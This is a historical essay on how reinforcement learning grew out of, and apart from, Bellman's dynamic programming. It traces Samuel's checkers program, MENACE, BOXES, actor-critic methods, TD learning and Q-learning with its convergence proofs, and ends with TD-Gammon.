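In his 1961 book *Adaptive Control Processes*, Bellman set out to make deterministic, random and adaptive problems suitable for solution by machine. In June 1962 he wrote a RAND memorandum titled *Dynamic programming, intelligent machines, and self-organizing systems*. He returned to the levels of uncertainty in a 1964 memorandum, *Dynamic Programming, Learning, and Adaptive Processes*, and interpreted them as levels of intelligence. A machine learns in the simplest sense if its estimates improve until it has determined the unknown quantities, and in a higher sense if it can detect that its model of the uncertainty is too simple and adopt a richer one. He also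 noted that a decision maker often has to decide how much effort to spend on getting information, a choice that is part of the gambler's problem but was not part of the controller's.

Bellman said plainly that the computational methods worked when the state had few dimensions, but failed when it had ten or so or when it contained functions. He wrote that "we have not really come to grips with complexity", and that he had no idea how the human mind makes decisions when it faces masses of conflicting data.

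In the Soviet Union, Alexander Feldbaum published a theory of "dual control" in 1960 and 1961. The control is dual because an action both steers the system and tests it, so a controller may do well to disturb a machine slightly to see how it responds. Control engineers still treat dual control as a branch of their subject, and *Adaptive Control*, a lecture from Lund University's engineering faculty (LTH), has a separate part on it. Others extended Bellman's enlarged state to MDPs with unknown transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning researchers now call the result a Bayes-adaptive MDP, a name Michael Duff used in his 2002 thesis. AIXI is the same construction with a prior over all computable environments.

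The trouble with a Bayes-adaptive MDP is its size. Suppose the factory owner knows the machine's two states but none of the transition probabilities. She can run a good machine, run a worn one or repair a worn one, and each of these can leave the machine good or worn, so she has to keep six counts. There are about 3.5 million ways to divide fifty days among six counts, although not all can occur. A machine with ten levels of wear and two actions at each level would need 200 counts, but Bellman had put the limit near ten.

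Practical reinforcement learning has mostly avoided this by leaving the information out of the state. The learner treats the world as an ordinary MDP with unknown parameters, estimates values only for the physical states, and explores by a simple rule, such as occasionally picking a random action. The table is then no larger than it would be if the probabilities were known.

With the simpler model, the learner can no longer calculate the value of information. If the left lever won with probability 0.52, a gambler who always chose the higher estimate would pull it twice and expect 1.04 wins, while the Bayesian gambler would try the right lever first and expect 1.093. That loss matters over two pulls, but much less over the thousands of games a simulated player can play, because a little random exploration finds the better lever anyway. This is probably the main reason the simpler model won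 out, though it is also much easier to program.

The claim that Bellman made his theory without learning in view fits his work on bombers and stockpiles in the early 1950s fairly well. It was already doubtful by the end of 1954 and is wrong for 1959, when Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that learned from play. A different version of the claim, which its usual defenders don't make, still has some force. Bellman designed the adaptive theory for learning machines, but practitioners largely passed it over because it required too much computation. Reinforcement learning took up the ordinary MDP with known probabilities, which he had introduced in 1957 for an equipment replacement problem.

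## How did reinforcement learning grow up without Bellman?

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the basic principle of reinforcement learning in 1911. His law of effect says that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response when the same situation recurs if the result was satisfying, and less likely if it was unpleasant.

In 1948, Alan Turing sketched a machine that would learn by trial and error. When its table had no action for the current situation, the machine would pick one at random and enter it tentatively. A "pain" signal would cancel all the tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal would make them all permanent. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges*, quotes the design and notes that Turing did little to develop it. An obvious weakness is that one pleasure signal would make every tentative choice permanent, including any bad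 ones.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel estimated in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that exploring every path through the game would involve about $10^{40}$ choices of moves. His checkers program therefore looked only a few moves ahead (usually at least three, and more when a capture was pending) and scored each position it reached.

The program calculated the score with what Samuel called a scoring polynomial, a weighted sum of features of the board. The most important feature was the program's advantage in pieces. Samuel fixed its weight himself because it defined the program's goal. With the sign reversed, the program would have learned to lose its pieces. In his main experiments, the program chose 16 other features from a list of 38, which included mobility and control of the centre, and learned their weights.

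To choose a move, the program worked back from the scored positions to the present one. At each of its own turns it took the branch with the highest score, and at each of its opponent's turns the branch with the lowest. The resulting score for the present position was its backed-up score.

Samuel tried two ways of learning. In one, rote learning, the program stored positions from its games with their backed-up scores. When a three-move search ended at a stored position, the stored score already reflected three more moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. At first it moved aimlessly in won positions, because every path led to a win eventually. Samuel fixed this by shrinking a score slightly each time the program backed it up by one move, so that a quick win was worth more than a slow one. A discount factor has the same effect in an MDP.

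His other method, learning by generalization, adjusted the weights. Suppose that the polynomial gives a position a score of 12, and that after the program's move and the opponent's reply the backed-up score is 20. The difference, which Samuel called delta, is +8. The first score was probably too low, so the features that counted in the program's favour deserve more weight and those that counted against it deserve less. In Samuel's words, he was trying to make the score of the current position "look like" the score at the end of the likeliest chain of moves. (The program did this indirectly, by keeping a running record of how often each feature's sign agreed with the sign of delta and setting the weights from that.)

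This is bootstrapping, because the program corrected one estimate using another estimate rather than the result of the game. Samuel saw that earlier and later scores would also agree perfectly if the polynomial measured something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. He relied on the compulsory piece-advantage term to prevent this.

The program used the results of games only for a cruder check. During self-play, a learning version called Alpha played a version called Beta, whose weights stayed fixed during each game. If Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. If Alpha lost too many games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to force it to try something different.

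In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its weights swung wildly. After Samuel made several changes, including slower replacement of features, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. The two results are not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights for part of the second series. People who played the program after the first series called it a better-than-average player, although it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than its author in eight or ten hours of machine time.

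Samuel's checkers program never reached master level. Samuel reports in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games against it by mail in 1965 and drew one hurried game across the board. By then the program, the best-known one to learn by trial and error, had largely turned to imitating experts. The weights it used against Hellman came from about 150,000 moves in published games, mostly by masters, and Samuel treated each published move as the correct answer. The program could study 300 to 600 published moves a minute, compared with about one move a minute in actual play.

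### The credit-assignment problem

Samuel's delta helped with a difficulty that Minsky named the credit-assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). A game of chess or checkers ends in a single win, loss or draw that depends on a vast number of decisions, and the problem is to work out which of them deserve the credit or the blame. Minsky asked whether each of a million decisions that went into winning a game could receive a millionth of the credit. He thought that this worked only where the decisions were nearly independent of each other, and that systems with such independent decisions could not solve hard problems.

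His example of failure was a machine that Richard Friedberg designed to write computer programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran them, and after each success made the individual instructions in that program more likely to reappear. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so rewarding it alone makes little sense.

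Delta gave Samuel's program something to learn from at almost every move, so it did not have to wait for the end of the game. In the first experiments, however, the program ignored small deltas, and Samuel found that it credited the positions just before a spectacular move rather than the earlier ones that had made the move possible. To correct this, he measured delta over a longer stretch of play, until it was large enough to count.

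### Samuel and Bellman

Samuel's checkers program backed up scores from later positions to earlier ones, which is the basic operation of dynamic programming. Yet Barto reports that he and his colleagues found no publication by either Samuel or Bellman that refers to the other's work. He suggests that early AI researchers had too little contact with those in control engineering and operations research, and adds that checkers was far from the problems that interested Bellman.

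Bellman knew of Samuel's work on checkers. Bellman (1964), *On the Application of Dynamic Programming to the Determination of Optimal Play*, is about chess and checkers. The journal version came out in 1965, and Haworth (2020) reprints it as a supplement to *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables*. In the paper's second sentence, Bellman calls Samuel's checkers program the most successful of its kind, and he cites a 1963 reprint of Samuel's 1959 paper. He also lists four reports on games and pattern recognition that he wrote for Hughes Research Laboratories in 1964.

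Bellman let $f(p)$ be 1 if the position $p$ is a win for White, −1 if it is a loss and 0 if it is a draw, with White to move. Then

$$f(p) = \max_{W}\,\min_{B}\, f(p_{WB}),$$

where $p_{WB}$ is the position after White's move $W$ and Black's reply $B$. This is a Bellman equation with an opponent in it. It has no immediate reward, because only the final result counts.

Samuel's program applied the same rule for a few moves and then used the scoring polynomial in place of the unknown $f$. Bellman did not point this out or mention Samuel's method of learning. He wrote that the equation was useless for computing whole games of chess because there were too many positions, and that approximation was impossible because nobody understood the structure of the game well enough. Yet he and Dreyfus had proposed storing value functions as polynomials in 1959, the same year Samuel published a program that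 learned such a polynomial.

Bellman looked for exact solutions instead. In a chess ending with only kings and pawns, pawn moves and captures are permanent, and all other moves are reversible. He proposed grouping all positions that can be reached from each other by reversible moves. Only the two kings change place within a group, so it contains at most $64^2 = 4{,}096$ positions, which the computers of the day could store. A computer could then solve the last groups first and work backwards. He predicted that checkers would be completely solvable within ten years. It took until 2007, when Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

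Barto's finding may still be right about Samuel, whose 1959 paper does not refer to Bellman. But in his 1961 account of Samuel's program, Minsky noted that in some problems one can do the backing-up analytically, using methods such as Bellman's dynamic programming, and he cited Bellman's 1957 book. Even so, nobody in the 1960s seems to have seen that Samuel's way of learning a score might be a practical way to approximate the function that Bellman thought out of reach.

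### Matchboxes and a pole on a cart

In Britain in 1961, Donald Michie built MENACE, a machine that learned to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) using matchboxes instead of a computer. It had about 300 boxes, one for each essentially different position it could face. Each box held beads whose colours stood for moves. To play, Michie found the box for the current position, drew a bead at random and made the move it indicated.

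After a win, he returned each bead he had drawn to its box and added three more of the same colour. After a draw, he returned the beads with one extra each, and after a loss he kept them out. The box for the opening move had four beads for each of three moves (corner, edge and centre). If MENACE opened in the centre and won, that box would hold seven centre beads out of 15, and the chance of opening there again would rise from 33 to 47 per cent. After a loss, it would fall to 27 per cent.

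MENACE implemented Thorndike's law of effect with matchboxes and beads. It had no scoring polynomial and did not look ahead, so it had to assign credit using only the result of the game. Michie made late moves count for more by starting the boxes for later positions with fewer beads per move, so that a single result changed the move probabilities more. This method is reasonable in a game where the machine makes at most five moves, but it would not work for checkers.

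Michie and R. A. Chambers applied the same idea to a control problem in 1968. A pole is hinged to a cart on a short track, and at each moment the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Bernard Widrow and Fred Smith had already trained a machine on this task by showing it the right pushes. Michie and Chambers's program, BOXES, received only a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track.

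Four numbers describe the state: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed. Since these vary continuously, no table could have an entry for every state. Michie and Chambers divided the range of each number into intervals, five each for the position and angle and three each for the two speeds. This made 225 boxes, and the program treated all states in a box alike.

For each box, BOXES recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push left and after a push right. Suppose the cart enters one box at steps 40 and 90 of an attempt, the program pushes left both times, and the pole falls at step 100. The program then adds lifetimes of 60 and 10 steps to the record for "left" in that box. In the next attempt, it uses whichever push has the longer average lifetime in each box, with some allowance for a push it has rarely tried. Older results gradually counted for less,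 because they came from when the program was worse at handling the other boxes. With practice, the program learned to keep the pole up for long periods.

If the controller earns a reward of 1 for every step before failure, the average lifetimes are rough estimates of the value of each action in each state. BOXES obtained them from complete attempts, without bootstrapping or a model of the cart.

Michie also came close to dynamic programming when he proposed memoization in 1967. A program that uses memoization saves the results of calculations so that it can look them up later. Barto describes dynamic programming as memoized search, and he says that Michie was well aware of the connection between memoization and trial-and-error learning.

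### Why the work thinned out

Few people followed Samuel and Michie. When Barto and his colleagues reviewed the early literature in the late 1970s, they were surprised that trial-and-error learning had largely disappeared from machine learning research. Barto argues that this was partly because researchers confused it with supervised learning, in which a teacher provides the correct output for each example and the machine reduces its error. A reward doesn't identify the correct action, so the learner has to try different ones.

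Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, for instance, simulated a neural network that learned from reward in 1954, but their next paper, in 1955, was entirely about classifying patterns. In 1960 Widrow and Marcian Hoff described their supervised method as "trial and error", comparing it to a boss who keeps experimenting with the structure of a worker. Widrow later studied actual trial-and-error learning with two colleagues, and in 1973 they called it "learning with a critic", as opposed to learning with a teacher. Barto calls this work an isolated foray. The mathematical study of simple systems that learn from reward also continued, following M. L. Tsetlin's work in the Soviet Union, but had little influence on AI.

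The other cause was the turn towards symbolic AI, which tried to produce intelligence by manipulating explicit statements and goals. Symbolic AI researchers regarded trial and error as a typical "weak method". Minsky had already written in 1961 that he was not convinced gradual, statistical learning should play a central role, because an intelligent machine should more often learn something definite from a single experience.

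The results gave them some reason for this view. In an unpublished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel admitted that even players below master level had learned to lead his later program into positions it played very badly. He called its improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the procedure. He wanted experts to tell the program how they thought.

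### Klopf and the actor-critic system

Harry Klopf, a physiologist who worked for the US Air Force, wanted to go back to learning from reward. In 1972 he proposed that each neuron is a hedonist that acts to get more of something like pleasure and less of something like pain. Richard Sutton recalls in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, that Klopf got the Air Force to fund a project at the University of Massachusetts because he was disappointed that machine learning had become pattern recognition.

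Andrew Barto joined the project as a postdoctoral researcher to find out whether Klopf's idea was new and worth pursuing. Sutton had found Klopf's work in the Stanford library, written to him, and come to Massachusetts as a graduate student on his advice. Barto and Sutton had about five years with few other duties. They later dedicated their textbook to Klopf's memory.

In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson returned to the pole and cart with a system that had two learning parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chose the pushes. For each box it stored a number that made a push to the right more or less likely, and it added some randomness to keep trying both directions. The critic learned to predict, for each box, the penalty that would come if the pole fell.

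The critic's predictions let the actor learn before a failure occurred. Suppose the critic predicts −0.2 for the box the cart has just left and −0.6 for the one it has entered. The pole is still up, but the prediction has fallen by 0.4 (ignoring a small discount), so the actor becomes less likely to repeat its recent pushes in the boxes where it made them, with the largest change for the latest push. The critic uses the same difference to lower its prediction for the earlier box. In this way, low predictions gradually spread from boxes where the pole usually falls to the boxes that lead there. Samuel had corrected his scoring polynomial in much the same way, but here the predictions were based on an actual penalty rather than a feature chosen by the programmer.

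Barto, Sutton and Anderson compared their actor-critic system with BOXES in simulation. After the same number of failures, theirs had learned to keep the pole up for much longer. It could learn at every step, whereas BOXES changed its records only when an attempt ended and so learned less often as it improved.

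## How was trial-and-error learning recognised as approximate dynamic programming?

Ian Witten connected trial-and-error learning with dynamic programming in a paper he submitted to a journal in 1974 and published in 1977. He designed a controller for an MDP whose probabilities it did not know. After each step, the controller added the reward to its discounted prediction for the new state, then moved its prediction for the old state part of the way towards that sum. Sutton and Barto trace the work back to STeLLA, a trial-and-error learning system by the New Zealand researcher John Andreae.

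Barto and Sutton discovered Witten's paper in 1981, as they were finishing their actor-critic system. Yet in their view, nobody fully integrated dynamic programming with learning until 1989. Researchers may have had little confidence in Witten's theory. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, noted that Witten had only sketched a proof that the predictions would converge, and that the theorem now appeared to be untrue.

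Paul Werbos proposed similar methods in 1977 and called them "heuristic dynamic programming". In their 1989 paper *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, Barto, Sutton and Watkins name him as the first person they know of to suggest such methods in the context of dynamic programming. But his article was about forecasting global crises as well as models of intelligence, and it appeared in the *General Systems Yearbook*, where few AI researchers are likely to have looked. He argued for the connection again in 1987.

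### Temporal-difference learning

Sutton's 1988 paper treats learning as a problem of prediction. Suppose a forecaster estimates every day how likely it is to rain on Saturday, and says 50 per cent on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday. The usual way to learn is to wait until Saturday and then correct all the week's predictions according to whether it rained. Sutton instead raises the prediction for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's prediction is available. He called this method, which moves a prediction towards a later prediction of the same quantity, temporal-difference (TD) learning.

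For discounted rewards, let $V(s)$ be the current estimate of the value of state $s$ under some fixed policy. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the simplest TD method, TD(0), makes the change

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,].$$

The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The term in brackets is the TD error. Suppose the factory owner who never repairs her machine thinks a worn machine is worth 12. She runs it for a day, earns 2 and still has a worn machine, so her new evidence is $2 + 0.9 \times 12 = 12.8$. With a step size of 0.1, her estimate rises from 12 to 12.08. It will keep rising toward 20, the true value, where the error is zero.

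Sutton used a game to explain how a later guess could be a better guide than the actual result. A player knows from long experience that she loses nine times out of ten from a certain position. One day she reaches a position she has never seen before, moves from there into the bad position, and wins anyway. If she learns only from results, she will conclude that the new position is a winning one. A TD learner will conclude that it is bad, because it led to a position from which she usually loses. Sutton acknowledged that the TD learner would be wrong if the player always won from the bad position after arriving from the new one. The bad position would then lack the Markov property, because the outcome would also depend on how she reached it.

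Sutton also ran an experiment on a random walk along a row of seven states. Each walk starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end, and the learner has to predict the chance of finishing on the right. The correct predictions for the five inner states are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and presented each set repeatedly until the predictions settled. TD(0) made the smallest errors. The standard method of learning from final results made the largest, even though it provably fits the training walks best.

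The standard method also fits the luck in those ten walks. Sutton proved that TD(0) instead settles on the predictions that follow from the most likely transition probabilities given the data. These are the values one would get by estimating each probability from the walks and then solving the linear Bellman equation, but TD(0) finds them without estimating any probabilities. (When the learner saw each training set only once, TD(0) was too slow at passing information back along a walk. The best results came from a mixed method, TD(λ), which also corrects earlier predictions by smaller amounts.)

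Sutton hardly mentioned dynamic programming, however. Near the end of the paper, he described how to design a TD method by writing a recursive equation for successive predictions and using any mismatch to drive learning. He remarked that these steps resemble those for setting up a dynamic programming problem.

### A book in the Philips library

Christopher Watkins spent three unsuccessful years at Cambridge trying to formalize Piaget's theories of how intelligence develops in children. He then joined the AI group at the electronics company Philips in Surrey, still hoping to finish his PhD. In *Reinforcement Learning: some history*, Watkins recalls that Philips sent him to a machine learning workshop in California in 1987. He was bored during one talk and asked the speaker whether he had done any work on animal learning. The speaker replied that it had all been done. Sutton liked the question,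 introduced himself in the coffee break and gave Watkins some of his papers, including the 1983 paper on the pole and cart.

Watkins read that paper repeatedly on the flight home. The algorithm was simple, but he could not connect it with anything else he knew. He felt that some theory must explain why it worked, and looked for one in the company library. He considers it lucky that the library was small and rather out of date, because he found Bellman and Dreyfus's *Applied Dynamic Programming* (1962) there.

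Watkins learned from the book about MDPs and how to calculate optimal policies, but the calculations did not look like learning, because they required knowing the whole MDP. He then imagined a small animal living in an MDP whose structure it did not know. He asked whether the animal could learn an optimal policy from only the states and rewards it encountered, and how much it would have to remember.

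Watkins argued that reinforcement learning is dynamic programming done a little at a time, by an agent that experiences the MDP one state after another. This description fitted the actor-critic system and a family of other possible methods. He presented several of these methods in his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, submitted in May 1989. Barto was on sabbatical at Watkins's old college that spring and became his external examiner.

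Watkins wrote this account more than thirty years later, and he may have embellished the story of the chance find in a library. But his 1992 paper with Peter Dayan cites the 1962 book for the theory of dynamic programming, so evidence from the time supports at least the book's role.

### From the Bellman equation to Q-learning

The simplest method in the thesis, and the one that became famous, is Q-learning. Let $q_*(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards. In the factory, repairing a worn machine has the value 47.4 and running it has the value 44.6. Since the value of a state is the value of its best action, the Bellman equation becomes

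$$q_*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_b q_*(s',b).$$

This equation takes the maximum inside the average over next states, whereas the original took it outside. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, point out that this is convenient for deriving learning methods. The right-hand side is now an average over what might happen after one particular action, and a learner can estimate that average from samples without knowing the probabilities of the next states.

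To get a sample, the learner only has to take the action. The world then produces a next state with exactly the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. So the learner replaces the average reward with the reward it received, and the sum over possible next states with the one state it reached. If $Q$ is its current table of estimates, the sampled right-hand side is

$$r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b).$$

For any given table this target is correct on average, but a single sample may be far off. The learner therefore moves its estimate only part of the way:

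$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,].$$

Q-learning is thus value iteration that uses one sampled transition instead of averaging over all possible ones, and updates one table entry at a time rather than all of them in a sweep. It also resolves Watkins's question about memory, because the learner needs to store only one number for each action in each state.

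Suppose the factory owner has just bought her machine and knows nothing about it. She sets all three estimates to zero and uses a step size of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. Her first eight days might go as follows.

| Day | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Target | New estimate for this action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | run | 10 | worn | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | worn | run | 2 | worn | 2 | 1 |
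| 3 | worn | repair | 0 | good | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | good | run | 10 | worn | 12.03 | 8.51 |
| 5 | worn | repair | 0 | good | 7.66 | 4.96 |
| 6 | good | run | 10 | worn | 14.46 | 11.49 |
| 7 | worn | run | 2 | worn | 6.46 | 3.73 |
| 8 | worn | repair | 0 | good | 10.34 | 7.65 |

The repair on day 3 earns nothing, but its estimate rises because it leads to a good machine, which the owner already values at 5. From then on her table correctly ranks repairing above running, although both estimates are still far too low after eight days.

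On day 7 she runs the worn machine as an experiment, even though repairing it looks better. She calculates that day's target as if she will take the best-looking action on day 8, whatever she actually does then. This lets her keep experimenting while she learns the values of the optimal policy, which includes no experiments.

### Proofs of convergence

Watkins's thesis sketched a proof that the estimates converge to the optimal values. Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, wrote to tell him that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, which would mean that the estimates have zero probability of failing to settle on the right values. Sutton's theorem on TD(0) with new data had a similar limitation, because it concerned only the expected value of the predictions. Dayan and Sejnowski illustrate this weakness with a series of independent random numbers that have the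 same average. For example, if heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, every coin toss has an expected value of one half, but the results never settle down.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave a full proof for a finite MDP with bounded rewards. The learner must keep a separate table entry for each action in each state, and must try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$ that it uses for each entry must satisfy

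$$\sum_n \alpha_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n \alpha_n^2 < \infty.$$

Step sizes of $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$ meet both requirements. Because the first sum is infinite, the learner can move far enough to escape a bad starting guess. If the step sizes were $1/2, 1/4, 1/8, \dots$, they would add up to only 1, and the starting guess would always keep about 29 per cent of the weight in the estimate.

The second sum ensures that noise averages out. Suppose a repair works only four times in five, and the owner values a good machine at 50 and a worn one at 40. Her target is then 45 after a successful repair and 36 after a failed one, or 43.2 on average. With a constant step size of 0.5, a perfect estimate of 43.2 would drop to 39.6 after one failure, and it would keep jumping about. (The constant step size in the table did no harm only because nothing in that factory is random.)

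Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, which no real learner can do. They acknowledged that this condition may look strong, but argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a random world under a weaker one. The theorem also does not specify how long learning takes.

Their proof uses an imaginary card game. For each experience, the learner writes the state, action, reward, next state and step size on a card and puts it on top of a stack. The bottom card holds the starting guesses. To play an action in some state, a player looks down the stack for the first card that matches both, then tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player looks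 further down for another match. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting guess and stops.

After the first day in the factory, the stack has one card above the bottom one. Someone who plays "run" in the good state gets 10 half the time and the starting guess of 0 the other half, which averages 5, the same as the owner's estimate after day 1. Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates after $n$ steps are always the optimal values of the card game with $n$ cards. They also showed that the game's probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real MDP as the stack grows. The learner's table is therefore always the exact dynamic programming solution of a process built from its own experiences, even though the learner never builds a model.

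Jaakkola and colleagues objected that the card game works only for Q-learning and hides the method's connection to a much older theory. In 1951 Herbert Robbins, whose work on sequential experiments Bellman cited, published a method with Sutton Monro for finding the root of an unknown function from noisy measurements by taking smaller and smaller steps. The two conditions on the step sizes come from the theory that grew out of this method, called stochastic approximation.

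The newer proof combines that theory with the contraction argument for value iteration. Let $D$ be the largest error anywhere in the table. The reward in the target has the right average, and the value of the next state is wrong by at most $D$, so after discounting the target is wrong by at most $\gamma D$ on average. Each update therefore moves an entry towards a target that is, on average, closer to the truth than the worst entry in the table, and the shrinking steps average out the noise. The existing theorems did not quite cover errors measured by the largest entry, so Jaakkola and colleagues extended one from 1956. Their result also covers TD(λ). Tsitsiklis published a similar analysis in 1994, treating Q-learning as a stochastic approximation method built on the dynamic programming operator. None of these guarantees carries over to neural networks in general.

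### Why it took so long

The mathematics behind Q-learning was available long before 1989. Robbins and Monro published their stochastic approximation method in 1951 and Bellman introduced the MDP in 1957, so someone could have written down the algorithm by the end of the 1950s. A proof might have taken longer, and the computers of the time could have run it only on small problems.

Sutton and Barto are not sure what caused the delay, but they think the main cause was probably that the disciplines were separate and had different goals. The disciplines were not completely separate, since Minsky cited Bellman in 1961, Bellman cited Samuel in 1964, and Barto and Sutton had Witten's paper on MDPs in 1981. The difference in goals probably explains more of the delay. Barto and Sutton's early work on TD learning came out of theories of animal learning, and they were using it to model classical conditioning,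 in which an animal learns that one event signals another. An equation for optimal decisions was not obviously useful for modelling this.

They also mention a common view of dynamic programming as a calculation done in advance with an accurate model, which matches Watkins's first impression of the 1962 book. But engineers had combined dynamic programming with learning. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1992) reports that most methods in the engineering literature for controlling an unknown MDP first estimated a model from experience and then worked out the controls from it, which takes a great deal of computation at every step. Bellman's adaptive theory of 1959 also kept a model, in the form of beliefs about the probabilities. So the obstacle seems to have been the assumption that a learner needs some model before it can use the Bellman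 equation.

Their third suggestion, the least convincing of the three, is that the simplest form of dynamic programming works backwards from the last stage, while a learner has to go forwards. But a discounted MDP has no last stage, and Dimitri Bertsekas had published work in 1982 and 1983 on versions of dynamic programming that do not need orderly sweeps. Samuel's program had also been passing scores back from later positions to earlier ones, while playing forwards, since the 1950s.

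By the late 1980s, several researchers were arriving at similar ideas. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that Long-Ji Lin developed Q-learning independently. Two control researchers, A. Jalali and M. Ferguson, published a closely related method in 1989, but it needed an explicit model.

### Explaining one method and producing another

The actor-critic system that balanced a pole in 1983 was developed without Bellman's theory. Six years later, Barto and colleagues asked what task the critic had been solving. They started from the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. If the critic's estimates are wrong, the two sides of the equation differ, and the difference is an error that the critic can reduce. Calculating this error exactly requires the transition probabilities, so they substituted the reward and next state that actually occurred. This gave almost exactly the TD rule that the critic had used.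 The explanation did not improve the system's ability to balance the pole, but it identified what the critic was estimating and showed that the actor was doing something close to the improvement step of policy iteration.

Watkins derived Q-learning from the theory of dynamic programming. Someone who had never read Bellman might have come close by combining BOXES, which had stored a number for each action in each state since 1968, with the bootstrapping that Samuel's program had used since 1959. But they might well have updated each action's value from the action the learner actually took next, and that rule learns the value of the learner's current behaviour, including its experiments. Q-learning uses the highest value among the next actions instead. This maximum comes straight from Bellman's equation and lets Q-learning learn the optimal values.

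Even so, Watkins started from a working program rather than from the theory. He had read about a program that learned successfully and went to the library to find out why it worked. As a precedent for agent foundations, this suggests that an old theory of ideal decisions can lead to new methods, but here it did so only after other people had built a working system without it.

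## Did dynamic programming give reinforcement learning its vocabulary, its algorithms or its guarantees?

Reinforcement learning took almost all of its vocabulary and the outline of many of its algorithms from dynamic programming. It got far fewer guarantees, because most of the proofs hold only for problems small enough for their values to be stored in a table.

### Vocabulary

A typical reinforcement learning paper first defines an MDP, with its states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, and then a policy and its value function. These terms came from dynamic programming and optimal control. "Reward" and "reinforcement" came from psychology, and control engineers more often speak of minimizing a cost. Barto writes that researchers have developed most of the field's theory within the MDP framework.

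Dynamic programming's vocabulary can fit a problem badly even when reinforcement learning works on it. In the 1990s Barto's student Robert Crites trained a controller for four elevators in a ten-storey building, a system with more than $10^{22}$ states. Training covered 60,000 simulated hours and took four days on a workstation. In simulation, the controller beat the best existing rules that Barto and Crites knew of. Barto then tried to write down the transition probabilities that every MDP is supposed to have, but could not, because they depended on passengers arriving, buttons being pressed and cars moving, all at the same time. The simulator produced next states with the right frequencies without representing the probabilities explicitly, and the learning algorithm did not need them.

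Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to the vocabulary on more general grounds. They point out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but none of an agent. Q-learning, for example, is one procedure an agent might follow, not a model of agents in general. They also think that MDPs encourage researchers to treat learning as a search that ends once it finds the optimal policy, when it could be continual adaptation. Finally, they question the hypothesis that maximizing a reward signal can express every goal. A reward function can represent someone's preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms, one of which requires any two outcomes to be comparable, including outcomes as different as a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

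The first two complaints are partly about what reinforcement learning researchers chose to borrow from dynamic programming. Bellman and Kalaba added beliefs to the state in 1959, which supplied at least part of a model of an agent, but practitioners mostly left those beliefs out. The second complaint also applies to the convergence theorem for Q-learning, which requires step sizes to shrink, so a learner that meets this condition gradually loses the ability to adapt. Of these complaints, the first matters most to agent foundations researchers, because they are looking for the model of an agent that Abel and colleagues find missing, and decades of success with Bellman's vocabulary did not produce one.

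### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, learned to play near the level of the world's strongest grandmasters with little built-in knowledge of the game. A neural network estimated how good each position was, and after each roll of the dice the program chose the move that led to the position with the best estimate. It played against itself and used TD errors to correct its estimates. To adjust the network's weights, it used backpropagation, a method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error.

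Barto estimated that one sweep of classical dynamic programming through backgammon's roughly $10^{20}$ states would have taken the fastest computers of the day over 1,000 years. TD-Gammon needed more than a million training games. If a game lasts about 50 moves, the program visited at most one state in two trillion.

This was enough partly because real games never reach most of those states. Learning from played games is a Monte Carlo method, meaning that it uses random samples in place of exhaustive calculation. Barto and Michael Duff compared it with sweeps on the simpler problem of predicting the result of a fixed strategy. The work needed to reduce the error to a hundredth of its initial size grew rapidly with the number of states for sweeps, but did not depend on that number for Monte Carlo sampling. Sampling loses this advantage when someone needs very high accuracy. The other reason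 is that the neural network generalized from positions the program had seen to similar ones it had not.

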